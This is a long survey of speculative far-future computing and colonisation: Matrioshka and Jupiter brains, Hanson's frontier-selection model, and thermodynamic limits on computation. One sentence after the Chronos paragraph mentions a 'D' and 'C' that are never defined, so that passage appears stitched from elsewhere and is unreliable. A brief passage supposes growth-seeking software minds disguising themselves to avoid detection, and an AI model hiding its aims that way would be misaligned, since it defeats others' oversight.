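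Calculations support Leitl. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Doing it in 11 days would need only half a percent of the Sun's output, but it would put an average of 25 billion watts through every square metre of the surface, as much as 25 large power stations produce. Bradbury (1999), in *Planetary Dismantlement*, replied that the problem depends on how efficiently the machines convert the power without producing heat, and suggested sending it as laser light. He was right, but the losses would have to be tiny. At a thousandth of the pace, the job would take 30 years, which is still very short compared with the life of a star.

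Bradbury estimated that the finished machine would have 1,000 trillion to 10,000 trillion times the thinking capacity of the human population. With six billion people alive in 1999, that is equivalent to 6 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ human minds. Moravec's estimate of the population the solar system could hold was more than ten billion times the higher figure.

### One large machine or many small ones

Bradbury was arguing against the Jupiter brain, a compact, planet-sized computer built for speed. Sandberg thought the name probably came from Perry Metzger. Moravec had noticed that faster thinking makes the universe seem larger. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, which would feel like two weeks to a mind running a million times faster than ours. A fast mind therefore needs its parts close together, and a solid ball packs them as closely as possible.

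Bradbury objected that a ball the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and would use most of its energy to pump coolant through itself. Building many smaller balls doesn't solve the problem, because each one heats its neighbours on all sides, whereas a layer of a Matrioshka brain sends its heat only outwards. Past a certain point, the burden of shielding and extra cooling outweighs the benefit of shorter signal paths. He granted that a Jupiter brain might be quickest for a limited set of problems, and that such brains would work well if a solar system had only a few. For the largest problems he preferred one machine that used the star's whole output.

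Wei Dai, another member of the list, thought that the Matrioshka brain was wasteful because it collected energy, computed and erased bits in the same place. Only erasing information has to produce heat. A computer could avoid erasing anything, send its unwanted bits to the edge of the civilisation or to a black hole, and do its computing in a cold solid sphere. Bradbury found the black hole idea very interesting but rejected the sphere, since anything that cold needs enormous radiators, which make its signals travel further. In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, Bradbury (1999) conceded that size brings diminishing returns. A finished brain would therefore gain less from a second star, although Hanson objected that competition might drive it to expand anyway.

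Sandberg worked out three imaginary machines in enough detail to compare them.

| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Diamond-like ball, 9,000 km in radius | Swarm around a star, at the Earth's distance | Ball of quark matter, 100 km in radius |
| Raw material | Carbon, 1.8 times the Earth's mass | The planets of a solar system | Half the mass of a star cluster |
| Storage (bits) | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁵² | 5 × 10⁶¹ |
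| Operations per second | 10⁴⁹ | 10⁵¹ | 10⁸⁵ |
| Bits erased per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ | 7 × 10⁵³ |
| Typical signal delay | 0.03 seconds | 11 minutes | 0.0004 seconds |

Zeus, the Jupiter brain, is almost all wiring, with processors only in a crust 1,350 metres thick. At 4 kelvin it can radiate only 10 billion watts, so it can erase just one bit for every 40 million billion operations. Uranos, the Dyson sphere, can erase one for every 130,000 or so. Zeus would be good at long, self-contained calculations, but correcting errors and communicating with the outside world both require erasing bits. Sandberg suggested putting machines like Zeus in orbit beyond Uranos to store information while Uranos did the processing, which would combine part of what Dai and Bradbury each wanted.

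Chronos would be by far the fastest, but nobody knows whether quark matter can be stable enough to compute with. It would run on a billion miniature black holes and use up the rest of its star cluster in a million years. Sandberg wrote that its performance "might not be worth the cost", and that the difficulty of writing software could make other giant computers uneconomical as well. D can therefore stay larger than C for ever, without a crossover, even for builders who care only about computing.

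Sandberg expected such machines for a reason close to Moravec's. When parts of a civilisation compete for something scarce, they expand the supply, and their growth creates new demand. He also cited the view that everything intelligent beings do, including art and emotion, is a form of information processing. Even if that is right, it shows only that a computer might be able to do all these things, and on Margolus's account a forest also processes information.

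### From cyberspace to the noocene

Most of Reason's argument was therefore available by 1992. Moravec describes minds that run as software, matter that is worth most as a computer, and a conversion that spreads outwards from the Sun. He also includes a form of the selection premise, since programs that can't pay their way disappear while others grow. But his workers charge for converting matter, which Reason expects to cost almost nothing.

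Moravec had already described minds that edit themselves by turning down their boredom, enlarging their memories and buying new ways of thinking. Reason added the claim that an urge to grow would spread among such edits. Moravec's minds change themselves to think better or more cheaply, under market pressure, so his forecast depends more on scarcity than Reason's does.

Reason also left out the customers, the banks and the bankruptcies. In Moravec's market, "economically efficient" has a definite meaning, because the output is whatever other minds will trade memory and computing time for. Moravec was mainly interested in the settled interior, where every atom has an owner. He said little about the race for unclaimed stars, or about how much the winners would have left for thinking after using resources on the race. Hanson took up that problem in 1998.

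## Competition among colonists, 1998 to 2026

Hanson produced the only formal model of the selection premise, that growth-seeking minds become the majority. The model covers the edge of settled territory, where a star belongs to whoever lands first. Growth-seeking minds do prevail there, but they use their matter for travel and have no need for giant computers.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, took up Carl Feynman's suggestion that a selection effect might eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Astronomers had mostly relied on their own ideas about advanced societies. Some expected life to fill every niche, while others, such as Newman and Sagan, expected societies to outgrow expansion. Hanson tried to avoid such guesses by arguing that if colonists have varied aims, act on them independently and pass them on to their colonies, the front of the expansion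 will eventually consist of whichever colonists moved fastest.

### Seeds, oases and the leading edge

In the model, space is nearly empty apart from oases, which are places rich in resources, such as stars. Colonists travel between oases as seeds, each of which can grow into a colony that launches more seeds. The leading edge is the outermost part of the expansion, where almost every oasis is still free. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis they have not reached, because the speed of light makes any police force too slow.

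An average colony must at least replace itself. Let R be the resources it has gathered by the time it launches, after paying for the launching equipment, and let C be the cost of one seed, so that it can launch R/C seeds. Let A be the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight. The number of new colonies is then

G = R / (C × A),

and a lineage in which G stays below one dies out. Among the lineages that meet this condition, the front belongs to the one with the highest average speed, x/T. Here x is the distance from one colony to the next, and T is the time from one landing to the next, including both the stay and the flight.

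At the leading edge, this competition pushes G down to exactly one. If each colony at the front founds two others, it could launch a little sooner, or aim a little further, and still replace itself. Colonies that do so become the new front, and this continues until no colony has surplus seeds to trade for speed. Like a plant, a colony that launches a million seeds then loses, on average, 999,999 of them.

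The speed of the front follows from the same reasoning. Suppose seeds fly at speed v, a fraction m of them fail in each light year, and a colony's resources are growing by a fraction g a year when it launches. The front then moves at a speed w, where

1/w = 1/v + m/g.

To advance one light year, the colonization front takes the flight time plus the time a colony needs to grow replacements for the seeds it will lose. If seeds fly at half the speed of light, losses are 1% per light year and growth is 10% a year, each light year takes 2 years of flight and 0.1 years of growth, so the front moves at about 48% of the speed of light.

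Suppose one lineage sets aside some resources for thinking, so that its colonies grow by 9% a year. Its front moves only half a percent more slowly, but after 10,000 years it is 25 light years behind, and others have already claimed the good stars on its path. Colonists at the leading edge therefore turn matter into seeds, fuel and launchers. They have to think well enough to build ships and choose targets, but any further thinking slows them down.

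Colonists also gain a lot from tougher seeds. If the risk of failure is the same in every light year, halving it reduces A to its square root. If A is a trillion, for example, a trillion ordinary seeds are as effective as a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

Colonists under this pressure don't leave an oasis until its growth starts to slow. Hanson inferred that if our descendants behaved this way from the start, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has sped up over history, began to slow. Conversion of the solar system could therefore be far along before anyone left.

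### Behind the front

Most colonists eventually fall behind the front through bad luck, and most of the settled volume is a long way behind it. Hanson assumed that these stragglers keep their ancestors' preferences and try to catch up. They would skip any project with slow returns, which probably includes enclosing a star or extracting its mass. He compared the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The region behind the front could be large, quiet and full of unused resources, with occasional untouched areas.

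Hanson thought our solar system might be one of those. In March 1998, during a discussion of his idea on the Extropians list, Leitl asked where the artefacts were. Hanson answered that the colonists may not have stayed long enough to build visible ones. Wei Dai had suggested that competing regions might concentrate on their borders and leave their interiors alone, but Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long.

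His paper described what such a wave should leave behind. There might be abandoned mines and launchers where the best resources used to be, wrecked seeds between the stars, and a local shortage of whatever supports the fastest growth. There should also be a distant wall of fresh activity. These predictions can be tested, which makes his explanation of the empty sky better than most. But he worked with general functions and never put numbers on them, so nobody can say how thick or bright the wall should be.

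He also never estimated how much the race would consume. His model would fit equally well whether colonists used up each star or took a few years of its light and moved on, although the title suggests enormous waste. The amount matters for the cosmological noocene because anything the race leaves is available to whoever comes next.

Hanson admitted that a slower wave of colonists with different preferences might well follow the first. They could live on resources that grow too slowly to interest the first wave. If the second wave moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would at any moment have covered less than half the volume the first had. But it would eventually reach every star the first wave passed. For example, a wave moving at half the speed of light would reach a star 10,000 light years away after 20,000 years, and one moving at a quarter of the speed of light would reach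 it after 40,000. The race may therefore only delay conversion.

### The forecast for the year million

Ten years later Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, applied the model to our own descendants a million years from now. This 2008 chapter sets out what he had to assume:

- Nothing travels faster than light, and no aliens get in the way.
- Technology has almost stopped improving, and nearly everyone has the same.
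- Key resources sit at oases. Each has a limited stock that colonists can use quickly, and developing neighbouring oases together saves little.
- Seeds, anything from a grain of pollen to a battleship in size, use up resources that nobody can quickly reuse. Most die on the way, and none can reliably cross a million light years in one rapid trip.
- Invading an oasis that somebody has begun to develop costs more than it gains, though destroying one from a distance might be cheap.
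- Colonists differ in personality and pass their personalities on over many generations, without much coordination between distant colonies.

Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that this package would fit at least 5% of our descendants reasonably well. That is modest for a theory of where selection leads, and much weaker than the "economic inevitability" in Reason's essay. He thought the package would be useful as a baseline even if it turned out to be badly wrong.

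The chapter keeps the hard life at the frontier, which he thought had no room for "solar-system-sized Matrioshka Brains", but changes what happens afterwards. A colony loses very little speed by leaving a few settlers behind when its seeds depart, so selection against doing this is weak. Those settlers can then develop their oasis, or send seeds to deserted ones nearby, until they fill a dead and empty region. Since a developed oasis can hold off invaders with few resources, whoever settles first keeps it.

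Hanson had little to say about what these settlers would want. Their habits would depend on accidents in how their ancestors at the frontier passed on behaviour, which he called "somewhat arbitrary". Some settlers would stay behind to use the matter, which supports the idea of a noocene. But if their habits depend on accidents, we lose the reason to expect them to use it for computing. They might build Matrioshka brains or keep whole planets as parks.

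### How much room selection needs

Selection takes time and room to expand. If one lineage doubles its holdings every 700 years, and another starts at a thousandth of the size but doubles every 350 years, the second catches up after about 7,000 years. By then it has grown a millionfold and the first a thousandfold.

If matter runs out first, the faster lineage never catches up. Its share is only 8% when the two lineages together own 100 times what the larger one had at the start. That share reaches 73% if there is room for 10,000-fold growth, and 97% if there is room for millionfold growth. Reason's premise requires the growers to become the majority before all the matter is claimed, so it depends heavily on how many growers there are at the start.

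Settling new territory cannot sustain such growth for long, for the reason von Hoerner gave. Even if settlers travel at the speed of light, their territory grows too slowly to keep up with the faster lineage after about 1,500 years and the slower one after about 3,000. From then on, a lineage gains territory mainly by reaching new stars first, which is why the winners in Hanson's model are fast rather than numerous.

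Once every oasis has an owner, the outcome depends on defence. If seizing an oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth, lineages that want to grow can't gain by attacking their neighbours, and owners who prefer leisure can keep their oases. Owners could also refuse offers to buy them out. Selection would continue, because owners who manage their oases badly might still die out, and Hanson expected local pressures to favour some kinds of settler eventually. But owners would only have to survive on their own land, which is much easier than outgrowing everyone else.

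Nobody knows whether attack will take fewer resources than defence. If it does, selection can continue indefinitely even after all territory is occupied, and every owner has to arm. In Hanson's account, defenders have the advantage because seeds are small and take a lot of resources, while even a young colony can use local matter. His doubts about long-range weapons complicate this, since a threat to destroy an oasis might persuade its owners to hand over part of it.

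### Long jumps and patient settlers

Hanson's result also depends on the number of generations. In a model that Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong published in 2013, a small part of one solar system is enough to launch probes straight to other galaxies, and each galaxy then fills up from its first arrival. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) contrasted these long jumps, which leave only a few generations for competition to act on, with the short trips of Hanson's seeds, which allow many.

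Suppose one strategy leaves 1% more descendants per generation than another. If seeds travel 100 light years at a time, crossing 100,000 light years takes 1,000 generations, and the advantage compounds to about 21,000-fold. If they travel 10,000 light years at a time, the crossing takes ten generations, and the advantage is about 10%. The realistic distance depends on how many seeds survive a long flight. Hanson assumed that frequent stops are the quickest way to cover a great distance, because more seeds are lost the farther they fly.

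Sandberg also calculated how probe speed depends on the share of matter burned as fuel. If a group makes a fraction *f* of its matter into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) of the speed of light. Burning half the matter gives 87%, and burning nine-tenths gives 99.5% but leaves a fifth as many probes. Beyond a certain speed, collisions with dust destroy the probes, so more fuel doesn't help. By his figures, one solar system's worth of matter is enough to send 5.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes, about a fifth of the mass of the asteroid Vesta, to each of ten billion stars at 96% of the speed of light. He concluded that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources.

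But gathering more resources early on can still be an advantage. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe to a star 200 light years away at 83% of the speed of light, and it arrives after 240 years. A poorer rival's probe can reach only 55% of the speed of light and would take 361 years. If the rival first spends between 7 and 40 years gathering matter from nearby stars, it can arrive before the rich group, in as little as 214 years. The rich group could have done the same, so both have a reason to grow before they travel.

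Rivals could also waste resources by sending too many probes. Sandberg noted that once rivals have reached the speed limit, each probe is like a lottery ticket, and sending more can use up any amount of matter. Suppose that each rival's chance of getting a star equals its share of the resources all rivals commit to that star. Two equal rivals then do best to commit a quarter of the star's value each, so the race uses up half the value. Ten equal rivals would use up 90% of it between them. Waste on this scale requires extra probes to keep improving the odds. If the first probe to land can hold the star, sending more just behind it achieves nothing.

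Settlers who want the stars for something other than expansion can spread as fast as those who care only about expanding, then turn to their own aims once they are safe from competition. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012. A probe already has to carry the knowledge to build an industry, so instructions for what to do afterwards add almost nothing to its weight. If the instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of ten billion light years.

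Over an infinite distance even that would be decisive, but the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. Because the race ends, patient settlers would own a share close to the one they started with. Hanson similarly found that small diversions, such as leaving a few settlers behind, reduce speed only slightly. The reply weakens the selection premise considerably. Any patient mind can use growth as a means, whether it wants computers, parks or sculptures, so we can't infer from who wins the race what they will do with the matter.

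Patient settlers would have to stay patient for a very long time. Assadi thinks advanced AI might manage this, because errors in digital records can be corrected, a machine need not die and be replaced by a successor, and its owners could restore an earlier copy if its goals drifted. The selection Hanson describes requires variation, so accurate copying would slow it. But accurate copying wouldn't remove differences already present at launch, and Hanson thought one or two colonists determined to win the race might suffice over enough generations.

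Patience also fails if settlers can travel faster by burning more resources. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith gives the example of a settler who burns an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. People who want the galaxy for something else would not do the same. Carlsmith calls agents that value only growth and consumption "locusts". He considers it an open question whether burning more adds much speed, and some people he knows are optimistic that it doesn't. Sandberg's calculation supports the optimists on speed, but his lottery tickets are a problem for them.

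### Choosing instead of competing

Bradbury objected more broadly to selection. In July 2003, on the Extropians list, he distinguished random evolution from evolution that a civilisation directs itself, and suggested that many or all technological civilisations would choose the same direction. He expected advanced life to prefer staying put and unseen. Hanson accused him of projecting his own desires on to everyone else.

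Hanson mainly argued that organisms already direct their own evolution. Genes influence whom people mate with and when, and in some organisms whether the mutation rate rises under stress. Software minds would carry their "genes" in their memories and could change them on purpose, but minds whose changes led to more copies would still become more common. This is a good defence of Reason's version of the selection premise, in which minds edit their own motives. Bradbury's argument required every civilisation, and every faction within it, to make the same choice, as Hart's rule requires.

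Hanson allowed one exception, a single power in control of all life on Earth. It could decide who reproduces and so steer selection as it liked, at least until it met a power from elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a power a singleton.

Assadi generalizes the exception by defining an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which left early farmers hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers but fed more people per acre. Farmers won the fights over land, and nearly everyone eventually became a farmer. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete.

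A world government could prevent an evolutionary future by banning practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong agreements between independent powers could do the same, and so could a defensive advantage large enough to let people ignore their competitors. Assadi argues that an evolutionary future is hard to avoid if none of these exists, so its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. For example, if the chance of having no world government is 80%, the chance of then having no strong agreements is 70%, and the chance of then having no strong defence is 60%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least about 34%, leaving aside extinction and a takeover by AI. Anyone confident of escaping selection must therefore be confident that at least one of the three will exist.

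History gives some support to each side. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one place a day, and they policed the system themselves. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a government that lasted a million years before breaking up would leave most of the future to competition.

Minds that can read one another's code might keep agreements more easily. Assadi is cautious about this and describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software to verify that a country had dismantled its nuclear warheads. The code had to look correct to expert readers while secretly giving false results. The winning program would have accepted objects containing very little nuclear material. If inspecting a short program is that hard, a society of software minds can't count on spotting the first few growers,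 who would have a strong reason to look like everyone else.

Recent debate has turned to whether people should try to stop such competition. Carlsmith separates wasteful races that every contestant would rather avoid from conflicts with locusts. He is optimistic that settlers who want the stars for something other than expansion itself will agree to slow down, since all of them gain. Locusts gain nothing from a truce, so the only remedy is to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such prevention, but it also frightens him, because a power able to prevent locusts could also bring tyranny or stagnation.

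Carlsmith also asks how bad a locust world would be. Its inhabitants would have to be very intelligent, and might be conscious if consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself. A universe full of them would contain a lot of thought, though most of it would be about spreading to other stars. Carlsmith mentions Teilhard, one of the originators of the noosphere concept, as an extreme case of equating goodness with evolutionary success. Carlsmith doesn't share that view, and neither Reason's argument nor Hanson's model requires it.

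*Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) argues that adapting existing liberal institutions is a better way to manage the far future than inventing radical new ones. It answers several writers who fear that a good future is easy to miss, including William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who in 2025 described utopia as a narrow target. Hanson's race depends on property rights in unreached stars being unenforceable. If liberal law could extend property rights to those stars, and courts could enforce them, settlers would have much less reason to hurry. But under Hanson's assumptions, a court on Earth could not enforce its rulings on a colony moving away at half the speed of light.

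Any such rules would therefore have to come early. Sandberg warned that bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste once the settlers are out of contact. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there, to give people more time to decide how to divide them. Hanson's 2008 chapter implies a deadline. While the economy around the Sun is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced pursuers could overrun anyone who left without permission. As growth slows, the pursuers lose that advantage, just when the colonists in his model have the most reason to go.

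## How much computing matter and starlight can yield, 1961 to 2026

Physics limits how much thinking a star can support, whoever owns it. In the Fight Aging! essay, Reason treats matter as the scarce resource and mentions energy only in a list of support functions. For most kinds of computer, though, the amount of computing doesn't depend mainly on the amount of matter.

### The cost of erasing a bit

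Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found the basic limit in 1961. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* he pictured a bit as a particle in one of two hollows separated by a hump, with the left hollow meaning 0 and the right meaning 1. Anyone who knows that the particle is on the left can move it to the right without any net use of energy, by pushing it up the hump and recovering the same energy as it rolls down. But a computer that resets a bit to 1 has to use the same routine whichever hollow the particle is in, and no such routine exists without friction. The laws of frictionless motion work equally well backwards, so the reversed routine would have to send a particle from one starting point to two different places, which is impossible. The reset therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

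Resetting a random bit gives off at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. The reset halves the number of states the bit could be in, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires entropy elsewhere to rise by at least as much. The minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, and one thirtieth of that at 10 kelvin. Conventional computers give off around 100 million times the minimum for the sake of speed and reliability, according to *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020).

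Landauer also thought that a computer could not save energy by never erasing anything. It would have to keep every intermediate result, and preparing enough blank memory for the next program would use as much energy as the machine had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to avoid this problem. A reversible computer runs its program, copies the answer, and then runs the program backwards, which returns every scratch bit to its starting value without erasing it. In *Information is physical*, Landauer (1991) accepted that computing has no minimum energy use per step.

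No one can yet build a computer that gives off no heat. Edward Fredkin and Toffoli imagined one that computes through collisions between billiard balls on a frictionless table. Bennett calculated that even the shifting gravity of gas churning in nearby stars would randomise the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting such errors requires erasing bits, which gives off heat. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022), a follow-up to Earley's paper, gives a general proof that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings must give off some heat. A reversible computer can bring the heat per step arbitrarily close to zero, but only by running more slowly.

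### One kilogram at full speed

Energy limits speed as well. Margolus, who named computronium, and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a system with average energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant. That is about 6 × 10³³ states per second for each joule. Splitting the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total speed, because each one runs proportionately slower.

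Seth Lloyd of MIT applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). By E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so his "ultimate laptop" could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Ordinary computers are far slower because almost all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it isn't used for computing. They also use billions of electrons to hold each bit, which makes them reliable and easier to manufacture. To use all its energy, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. Nobody knows how to control or program such a computer.

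Cooling the ultimate laptop would be just as hard. Even if its logic were reversible, it would have to remove errors, and would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Lloyd calculated that at this error rate it would need 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the speed limit further, by a factor of a thousand for a highly parallel machine and a billion for a serial one.

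Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second if each of its roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei held one bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second. If each operation erased a bit at 300 kelvin, the kilogram would give off 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts and need a radiator with more than a hundred times the Earth's surface area. The Sun's entire output could power only about 13,000 tonnes of this material, and the asteroid Ceres alone has 70 trillion times that mass.

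### A Dyson sphere that computes

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated how much computing a whole star could support. Wright, an astronomer at Penn State, considered a sphere that does nothing but compute, erases bits at Landauer's minimum and radiates away all the energy it absorbs. The number of bits it can erase per second is

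r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*),

where L is the star's power, T is the temperature of the sphere and T* is the temperature of the star's surface. The middle term is the star's power divided by Landauer's minimum. The last term is slightly less than one because starlight arrives with some entropy of its own, which the sphere also has to get rid of. The factor of 4/3 reflects the fact that thermal radiation carries a third more entropy per joule than heat flowing into a solid or liquid at the same temperature.

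The Sun radiates 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts from a surface at about 5,770 kelvin. To radiate all that power at 300 kelvin, a sphere must be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and it can erase about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. Wright's earlier review, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), left out the factor of 4/3 and gave about 10⁴⁷ for a sphere at the Earth's distance. Caleb Scharf and Olaf Witkowski reached the same order of magnitude at 290 kelvin in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023). They concluded that one Sun could support at most about 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second, the unit engineers use to rate supercomputers.

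A colder sphere can erase more bits, but it has to be much larger. Far from the star, the erasure rate grows as the square root of the sphere's radius, and so as the fourth root of its area. If mass grows in proportion to area, doubling the material adds only about 19% to the computing, and doubling the computing takes 16 times as much material. The table shows the results for the Sun, assuming ideal computers and a sphere that weighs 80 grams per square metre, like office paper.

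| Temperature (K) | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Material (kg) | Bits erased per second | Bits per second per kg | Time for a signal to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,329 | 0.008 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁴⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 minutes |
| 300 | 1.7 | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 15 | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 9.7 × 10²² | 4.3 hours |
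| 10 | 1,550 | 5.4 × 10²⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 18 days |

The 300-kelvin sphere weighs slightly less than the Moon. The 10-kelvin sphere weighs as much as 28 Jupiters but computes only about 32 times more than the 300-kelvin one.

The first row shows the sphere that does the most computing per kilogram. If x is the sphere's radius divided by the star's, computing per kilogram is proportional to (√x − 1)/x², which peaks at x = 16/9, or about 1.8. The sphere's temperature is then three-quarters of the star's. For the Sun, that is over 4,000 kelvin, above tungsten's melting point of about 3,700. The 300-kelvin sphere computes about 55 times as much in total, but it has about 43,000 times the area, so it computes roughly 800 times less per kilogram.

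This agrees with Wright's paper, although the figure he quotes, about 1.6 stellar radii, is for a small swarm doing mechanical work. His formula for computing peaks at 16/9 stellar radii when the swarm is small, and at about 1.85 if the engines lose some energy in order to run at a useful speed. In practice the builders would go as close to the star as their materials allowed. They would also have to build a swarm, whose members would partly shade one another. Wright found that for a given area, the best swarm for computing orbits at about 70% of the distance of a complete shell. He expected real Dyson spheres to be fairly warm, since each extra kilogram adds so little output.

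He also found that nesting one shell inside another does not increase the number of bits erased per second at Landauer's limit. By his formula, an inner shell at 1,000 kelvin could erase 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ bits per second, and a 300-kelvin shell running on its waste heat could erase another 1.2 × 10⁴⁷. The total is 1.7 × 10⁴⁷, the same as the outer shell would achieve alone. With imperfect engines, the pair does worse than the single shell. Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, which nests shells in this way, is therefore a poor design for ideal computers.

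A Matrioshka brain might still make sense, mainly for builders whose computers are inefficient, although they would also have to be able to move planets. If a computer gives off far more heat than Landauer's minimum, and its heat per step doesn't depend on temperature, each layer can reuse the energy that the layer inside it has turned into heat. Wright calculated that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin, could together extract useful work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, while a single shell can never extract more than the star's output.

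### Cold and large, or hot and small

In *Slysh haloes*, Garrett (2026) replied that Wright's conclusion that Dyson spheres would be warm depends on material being scarce. Small, hot spheres do the most computing per kilogram, while large, cold ones do the most per joule. Builders with plenty of material and only one star would prefer cold spheres, and the longer they expected to last, the more the energy saved would outweigh the effort of construction. Garrett thinks nobody can tell in advance whether a real civilisation would be limited by material or by energy.

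He proposed a swarm of thin films in the outer reaches of a planetary system, at 5 to 28 kelvin, which for the Sun means roughly 100 to 3,000 times the Earth's distance. Its builders would use the small icy bodies that already orbit there. The films would need no energy for refrigeration at that distance. Beyond about 9 times the Earth's distance, high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without loss, would work without any cooling. The drawback is that colder radiators must be much larger. A watt of waste heat needs about 0.001 square metres of two-sided panel at 300 kelvin, 11 at 30 kelvin and 425 at 12 kelvin.

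Garrett is right that energy might be scarcer than matter, but this doesn't fit well with his own design, which catches only a tiny fraction of the star's light and so leaves plenty of energy unused. According to the table, a kilogram of film does about 25,000 times as much computing at 300 kelvin as at 10, so the builders would gain far more by moving the film closer to the star. Keeping it cold to save energy makes sense only once they are catching most of the light. A partial halo would need some other justification, such as hardware that fails when it is warm.

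### What more matter is worth

Machines that erase bits are therefore limited by energy and by their ability to shed heat, and matter is useful to them mainly as surface for collecting energy and radiating heat. The 300-kelvin sphere is nearly all collector and radiator, the opposite of Reason's ideal. Even if its processors were ten billion times slower than Lloyd's ordinary matter, they would make up less than 3 grams of every tonne.

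Using all of the 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of heavier elements that Sandberg counted outside the Sun would give the 300-kelvin sphere about 2,500 times as much material. At the same thickness, the larger sphere would cool to about 42 kelvin and compute about seven times as much. The last kilogram added would contribute about 1/44,000 as much computation as a kilogram in a small 1,000-kelvin swarm.

This changes the crossover, the point at which a natural body becomes worth more as a computer than left alone. Reason expected every body to reach it, but each asteroid the owners add to the sphere makes the next one worth less as a computer. Cheap manufacturing lowers the cost of rebuilding but doesn't stop this decline. If anyone places even a modest value on leaving Saturn alone, the owners might never dismantle it, even though they would readily have dismantled the first asteroid.

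The same arithmetic makes other stars more attractive. Using a second star like the Sun, with another Moon's mass of film around it, would double the computing. Doubling it around the Sun alone would take around 16 times the material. Mark objected to the essay that nobody needs the wider universe if there is enough computing power close by, but machines that erase bits would quickly reach the limit of what is available nearby. Physics therefore weakens the case for taking planets apart and strengthens the case for spreading to other stars, at least for owners who don't mind their computers being light years apart.

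### Ways round the limit

Extra matter helps reversible computers more. A reversible processor's heat per step falls in proportion to its speed, so at half speed it gives off a quarter as much heat per second. The same power can therefore run four times as many processors at half speed, which together do twice the computing. Doubling the matter adds 41% to the computing, compared with 19% for the sphere that erases bits. By this rule, 2,500 times the matter would give about 50 times the computing instead of seven.

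Earley worked out how this affects computing power as a machine grows. A computer that erases bits can use only a layer near its surface, because heat from the interior has to escape through the surface. If its radius grows a hundredfold, its computing power grows 10,000-fold. A reversible computer can use its whole volume, though not at full speed, so the same enlargement gives a 100,000-fold increase. She proved that no computer at a finite temperature can do better than this. Gravity would make a large enough solid ball collapse into a black hole, and would make even a stable one run slowly as seen from outside. Earley found that a thin shell would slow at most threefold.

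Errors may eliminate the advantage of reversible computers. Heat and radioactive decay cause faults throughout a machine's volume, and every repair erases bits. If faults are common enough, a large reversible computer is limited by its surface area, like any other computer. Earley thought faults might be rare enough for reversible machines to outperform conventional ones at almost every size, but nobody has built one large enough to test this.

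Matter can also store information, which in principle takes no energy, but storing unwanted bits instead of erasing them would use up matter far too quickly. At Lloyd's one bit per nucleus, the 300-kelvin sphere would fill the mass of the Moon every four seconds if it stored every bit. A society that wanted to keep a great deal of information could therefore run out of matter before energy.

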